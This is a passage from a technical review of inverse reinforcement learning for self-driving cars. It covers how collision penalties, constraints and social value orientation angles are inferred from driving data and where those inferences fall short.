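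Changing the circumstances would be more informative. Suppose a simulated driver and a real one both keep a two-second gap, then both switch to a van that takes much longer to stop. A driver who wants room to stop will drop back, while one who keeps the gap out of habit may not. A GAIL policy gives no basis for predicting which the real driver will do, because it was trained only to match how often people keep each gap in their own cars. Rahmani and colleagues list "counterfactual validity under intervention" among the requirements of traffic simulation that earlier surveys had not addressed together. For drivers' motives, the equivalent of Fu and colleagues' moved wall would be to learn a reward from people driving one vehicle, predict how the same people will drive another, and then record them driving it.

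## What recovered costs capture and miss about safety and intent

Most recordings of ordinary driving contain no crashes, so the collision penalty, the weight that matters most for safety, is the hardest to learn from them.

### The price of a crash

Suppose a cost function adds a penalty $k$ to any trajectory that ends in a collision. For one recorded clip, let $A$ be the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over the candidates that stay safe and $B$ the same sum over those that crash, leaving the penalty out of both. If the driver didn't crash, the penalty affects the loss only through the partition function:

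$$\ell(k) = \text{constant} + \log(A + B e^{-k}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dk} = -\frac{B e^{-k}}{A + B e^{-k}} = -P(\text{crash}).$$

If any candidate crashes, the model gives crashing some probability at every finite penalty $k$. Raising $k$ therefore always improves the fit, so no finite value is best, a problem statisticians call separation. If no candidate crashes, $B$ is zero and every penalty fits equally well, including a negative one. Wu and colleagues' sampler generates only collision-free paths, so it leaves the penalty undetermined.

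A fitted penalty usually comes out finite because of the regulariser, the term that discourages large weights. In their US-101 study, Huang and colleagues subtracted $\lambda$ times the squared weights from the log-likelihood. With $N$ similar clips, a learned penalty would then settle where

$$N \, P(\text{crash}) = 2\lambda k.$$

They trained on 35 clips per driver, with about 30 candidates each, and tried values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for $\lambda$. The table shows the penalty that this equation gives if the candidates differ only in whether they crash:

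| Clips | Candidates that crash | $\lambda$ | Fitted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6 of 30 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 35 | 6 of 30 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 35 | 6 of 30 | 0.001 | 6.5 |
| 35 | 15 of 30 | 0.01 | 5.7 |
| 3,500 | 6 of 30 | 0.01 | 8.5 |

The driver never crashes in any of these rows, so the differences reflect only the engineer's choices and the amount of data. A penalty of 4.6 is also unrealistic, because it implies a crash in about one of every 380 five-second clips, or one every half hour. Huang and colleagues fixed the penalty at 10 instead, which in this example implies a crash about every 120 hours, still about three a year for someone who drives an hour a day.

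Accident statistics could supply a finite penalty. If drivers crash once in 10,000 hours, the penalty that reproduces this rate is 14.4 when 6 of the 30 candidates crash and 15.8 when 15 do. Neither number measures how much drivers dislike crashing, because the model treats a crash as an option the driver occasionally picks, whereas real crashes mostly result from mistakes.

### Near-misses and failures

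Near-misses are more common than crashes, so the data can determine a finite weight on closeness. The implied penalty for contact then depends on the shape of the feature. Huang and colleagues' headway feature, $e^{-h}$, equals 0.37 at a headway of one second and 1 when the gap is zero. Whatever its weight, it penalizes a moment of contact only 2.7 times as much as a moment at one second. A different function could fit the same near-misses and make contact a thousand times worse.

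Some methods learn directly from failures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes how Shiarlis and colleagues extended maximum causal entropy in 2016 to look for a policy whose features match those of successful demonstrations and differ from those of failed ones. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that someone must label each demonstration as a success or a failure, and that the reward must be a weighted sum of known features.

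Labelling whole trajectories as failures is awkward for crashes, because a trajectory that ends in a crash can contain a lot of good driving. For example, a driver might keep a two-second gap, stop safely behind a queue and be hit from behind. A method that tries to differ from the failed trajectory on every feature could learn to avoid two-second gaps. To prevent this, someone would have to mark which part of the trajectory caused the crash.

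The separation problem also arises with preference labels. If every annotator prefers every safe trajectory to every crash, the fitted penalty grows without limit. The labels become informative when annotators compare a small risk with a certain loss. Someone who is indifferent between a one-minute delay and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a minor collision is treating that collision as equivalent to 10,000 minutes of delay. People may judge such trade-offs inconsistently, but recorded trajectories rarely include them.

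### Inferring what is forbidden

Perhaps avoiding collisions shouldn't be traded off against other terms in a cost function. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is more natural as a hard constraint. Their method takes the reward as known and infers which states, actions or features must be off limits to explain the demonstrations.

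Constraint inference builds on the maximum entropy model. Forbidding a set of trajectories with total probability $q$ makes each remaining trajectory $1/(1-q)$ times as likely. The best constraint therefore excludes as much probability as possible without excluding any demonstration.

Suppose a model based only on drivers' desire to save time predicts that 40% of trips will exceed 110 km/h, but none of 20 recorded trips does. Adding a 110 km/h limit to the model makes each trip 1.67 times as likely and all 20 together about 27,000 times as likely, which is strong evidence for the limit. But if one more driver reaches 118 km/h, the method can no longer infer a limit of 110, however many others obey it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. It therefore cannot learn most speed limits on real roads, because some drivers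 exceed them.

The likelihood also increases when the method forbids everything that no recorded driver happened to do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes preventing this with a penalty on the size of the forbidden set. The engineer's choice of regularisation setting partly determines what the method infers, as with the collision penalty.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on people walking around an obstacle. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty space, then used later walks to infer where the obstacle was. A similar before-and-after comparison could reveal roadworks missing from a map.

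Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a harder test from 3,041 scenes in the German highD recordings. Because nobody knows exactly which constraints the human drivers followed, they used artificial experts instead. They trained these experts to stay either below 40 metres per second or at least 20 metres from other cars, then tried to recover each rule from the experts' driving.

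Policies trained with four inference methods broke the speed rule in 14% to 33% of test drives and the distance rule in 19% to 41%. Those from the method with the lowest violation rates also scored very poorly on the benchmark's reward. These are weak results for rules that the researchers had built into the experts. Following the rules would not guarantee safety either, since a 20-metre gap at 40 metres per second is half a second.

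Liu and colleagues also added rule violations to the demonstrations in a simulated running task. The learned policies broke the rule more often as violations in the demonstrations increased. The maximum entropy method was the most robust, but its performance dropped sharply when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations.

### Adding a safety reward to imitation

Engineers can also specify the danger themselves and leave the rest to imitation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. Their training objective adds a behaviour-cloning term to ordinary reinforcement learning with a simple reward:

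$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\, 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\, -2,\, 0).$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. Each moment of contact with another vehicle reduces the reward by one unit, as does each moment exactly at the road's edge. Neither penalty comes from human behaviour. The reward does not depend on speed, so a scrape at walking pace is penalised as much per moment as a crash at 50 km/h.

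The researchers graded scenes with a classifier trained to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road in ten-second simulations, after training on the most difficult tenth of the data:

| Policy | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Progress, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
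| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus safety reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation. On the full test set, it covered less of the route and failed slightly more often, though the difference in failures is within the variation between training runs. The graded scenes come from a separate set of recordings, which may be why some policies did worse on the full set than on scenes graded as harder. The safety reward helped most where demonstrations were scarce, as Lu and colleagues expected, but in ordinary driving it mainly made the car slower.

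They also examined 40 failures of each of these two policies in difficult scenes:

| Type of failure | Adversarial imitation | Cloning plus safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something while passing | 16 | 8 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Crashed after entering another lane | 0 | 7 |
| Crashed after running a red light | 2 | 1 |
| Hit by a replayed vehicle that couldn't react | 6 | 15 |

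The safety reward reduced the share of failures that it directly penalises, such as clipping and leaving the road. It has no term for lanes, and lane errors became more common. Many of the remaining crashes may be artefacts of the simulator, because real drivers would often have braked.

Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost speed with little effect on safety, while a large one made performance worse. Jiang and colleagues' system had the same trade-off in 2025. The safety reward alone probably did poorly because it covered so little, not because demonstrations are generally necessary, since Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy drove naturalistically without any human data.

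### How people drive and how they want to be driven

A cost function that captured a driver's preferences perfectly might still be wrong for that driver as a passenger. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track. On a later day, they rode through parts of it in a simulated autonomous car that drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's, and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded driving so the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

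Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of four driving tasks. On average, the preferred style was significantly more defensive. The difference was clear in only two tasks, a lane change around a slow car and a left turn at a junction. In another lane-changing task, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and students on average preferred a bolder style.

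The students mostly preferred the style they *thought* was theirs. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the style they considered most like their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

This is a small study of mostly young people in a simulator without motion, which makes speed harder to judge. The main statistical test pools about 60 comparisons from 15 people, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. Basu and colleagues also note that the students could choose among only four styles, so their favorite may not be the style they would want given a free choice.

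A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), had similar findings. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred one like their own. Many failed to recognise their own style and gave it mediocre ratings. However, only 47% clearly noticed differences between the styles, so some of these preferences may be weak. The study also suggests that preferences could change as self-driving cars become more common.

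On US-101, using a separate cost function for each driver improved predictions, but that doesn't mean those drivers would want a car that used it. Passenger ratings are better evidence for comfort, since people can't easily demonstrate a driving style they only wish they had.

### Habits that the fit preserves

The maximum entropy model matches drivers' average features, so it reproduces their bad habits. If excess speed is a feature and drivers average 8 km/h over the limit, a car that samples its trajectories from the model will also average 8 km/h over.

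The weight can even have the wrong sign, as in the earlier example of a driver who seemed to prefer hard braking. If the candidate trajectories speed less on average than the drivers did, the fitted weight may reward speeding, although the drivers may just have been keeping up with traffic.

A planner that always chooses the lowest-cost trajectory, instead of sampling, can turn a common habit into a constant one. If 60% of drivers roll through a stop sign and 40% stop, and nothing else distinguishes the two options, rolling through has the lower cost and the planner will do it every time. Constraint inference doesn't help, because a single rolling stop in the data rules out a constraint against rolling through. This is why Aurora writes laws like the requirement to stop into its system as fixed rules.

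### Where drivers are going, and why

Researchers use "intent" to mean both where a driver is going and why she drives as she does. Given a cost function, a model can infer a taxi's destination from the first part of its route, or predict that a car is about to change lanes. These inferences can soon be checked against what the driver does. Explaining why the driver changed lanes requires inferring the cost function itself, and later events in the recording don't establish whether she was impatient, courteous or worried about the lorry behind.

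Planners can exploit drivers' motives without understanding those motives well. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward for human drivers and had a simulated car plan around their likely reactions. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes cars of this kind that inch forward at a junction or nudge into a lane to find out whether another driver will let them through. Such a car only has to predict that the other driver will brake to avoid a crash. If the car's cost function doesn't penalize inconveniencing that driver, it will use the prediction to push in.

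*Courteous Autonomous Cars* therefore adds a term for inconvenience to others, which also made a cost fitted to human drivers more accurate. Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, turns the balance between self and others into a single angle. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) writes it as

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\, U_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, U_{\text{other}}.$$

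An angle can represent how much a driver cares about herself relative to another person. At 0° she cares only about herself, at 45° about both equally, and at 90° only about the other person. *Towards Socially Responsive Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) credits Schwarting and colleagues with pioneering this approach for self-driving cars. According to *RACE-SM* (2024), they used the angle in a game-theoretic model to control the car and to estimate what human drivers intended.

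Maximum entropy IRL can estimate the angle from motion. In *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022), an automated car computes the angle at which the expected features of a nearby human's driving match the observed features, and updates this estimate as the human drives. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates a similar angle to improve trajectory prediction.

### What an act of courtesy reveals

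Suppose a driver slows to let someone merge, losing two seconds and saving the other driver four. If time is all that matters, she yields only when $4\sin\varphi > 2\cos\varphi$, or $\varphi > 27°$, so yielding looks like good evidence that she cares about others.

But letting the car in may also spare her the risk of a collision. If she values avoiding that risk at three seconds, she gains one second overall, and yielding makes sense at any angle above −14°, so even a slightly spiteful driver would yield. To infer her angle, the analyst needs to know how much weight she gives to risk, which is the hardest quantity to determine from ordinary recordings.

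The angle also depends on the units of utility. If an analyst doubles the numbers used for the other person's utility, a driver's angle falls from 45° to 27° even though her behaviour hasn't changed. Angles from studies with different utility functions are therefore not comparable.

Drivers may also simply copy each other. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, quotes an observation from 1969 that human drivers "follow each other like sheep". If a model leaves out this copying, its recovered costs will make a driver who slows because everyone ahead has slowed look considerate.

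Psychologists treat social value orientation as a personal trait and study it through how people divide resources between themselves and others. Researchers could give drivers a resource-division task and compare the results with the social value orientation angles inferred from their driving. Agreement between the two would be much better evidence about drivers' motives than a lower prediction error.

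### Choosing the orientation

A recent master's thesis from Delft skips the question of what drivers' motives are and lets the designer choose. In Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, the starting point is that recordings mix selfish and considerate drivers, so a single reward fitted to all of them may describe none. IQ-Learn is an IRL method that learns the long-term value $Q$ of each action and derives the reward from it:

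$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

Many rewards fit the same mixed data. Koev adds a penalty that selects one close to a target,

$$E\big[(r - \lambda R_\alpha)^2\big], \qquad R_\alpha = \cos(\alpha)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\alpha)\, r_{\text{social}},$$

where the designer sets the angle $\alpha$. The social reward is positive when the car slows for traffic near a junction and negative when it forces others to slow.

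The demonstrations came in equal parts from artificial drivers trained at 0°, 45° and 90°. The table shows how the learned policies did at a simulated junction without signals:

| Target angle | Measured angle | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Closest to the 45° drivers | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 0° | 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| 45° | 30° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| 90° | 131° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

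Changing the target produced clearly different driving from the same recordings, as intended, but none of the policies is safe. The selfish and 45° policies had about one collision for every two arrivals. The altruistic policy crashed least because it hardly ever crossed. The car earns its social reward at every step that it waits with traffic nearby, so it can earn a high reward by waiting indefinitely.

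Koev used artificial drivers because real recordings have no ground truth for social intent, and lists the hand-written social reward as another limitation. That reward also covers only vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists. The method expresses a car's social orientation as an explicit angle, so a regulator could check it. But the designer chooses that angle, so it provides no evidence about the people in the recordings.

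### If fixed rules carry safety

Many engineers would accept most of these criticisms but reply that a learned cost only needs to capture style, because fixed rules remove dangerous trajectories and the planner then uses the cost to pick the most natural of the rest. *Driving with Style* (2019) says the reward in its planner "influences the driving style of all policies without compromising safety".

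If the rules reliably exclude every crash, the value of the collision penalty makes no difference, which is a good reason not to worry that it is unidentified. This argument also fits the evidence that much of the safety in Uber's and Motional's planners came from hand-written rules and penalties.

However, style and safety overlap. Basu and colleagues measured style by headway, braking distance and turning speed, which also determine how much room a driver has for error. Suppose a rule forbids headways below one second, and two learned costs produce headways of 1.1 and 2.5 seconds, both of which obey the rule. If the car ahead brakes suddenly and the planner takes 1.5 seconds to respond, then at equal speeds and braking, the car with the 1.1-second headway hits it and the other stops in time.

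One way to test the defence is to keep the rules fixed, change only the learned cost, and count crashes and near-misses. Motional's comparison of tree search with and without the scorer is close to this test. Adding the scorer reduced collisions in simulated hard cut-ins and probably reduced safety takeovers on the road. If the scorer affected only style, neither should have changed. The search used a hand-written collision cost rather than a strict filter, so the scorer might have made less difference under a stricter rule. But a stricter rule also excludes more driving that people consider normal, as Motional's filter did.

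Rules against collisions also don't determine how the car should treat other people. A lane change passes a collision check even if the driver behind has to brake hard to avoid a crash. Whether the car makes that move depends on the learned cost, or on a penalty that an engineer has chosen for inconveniencing others.
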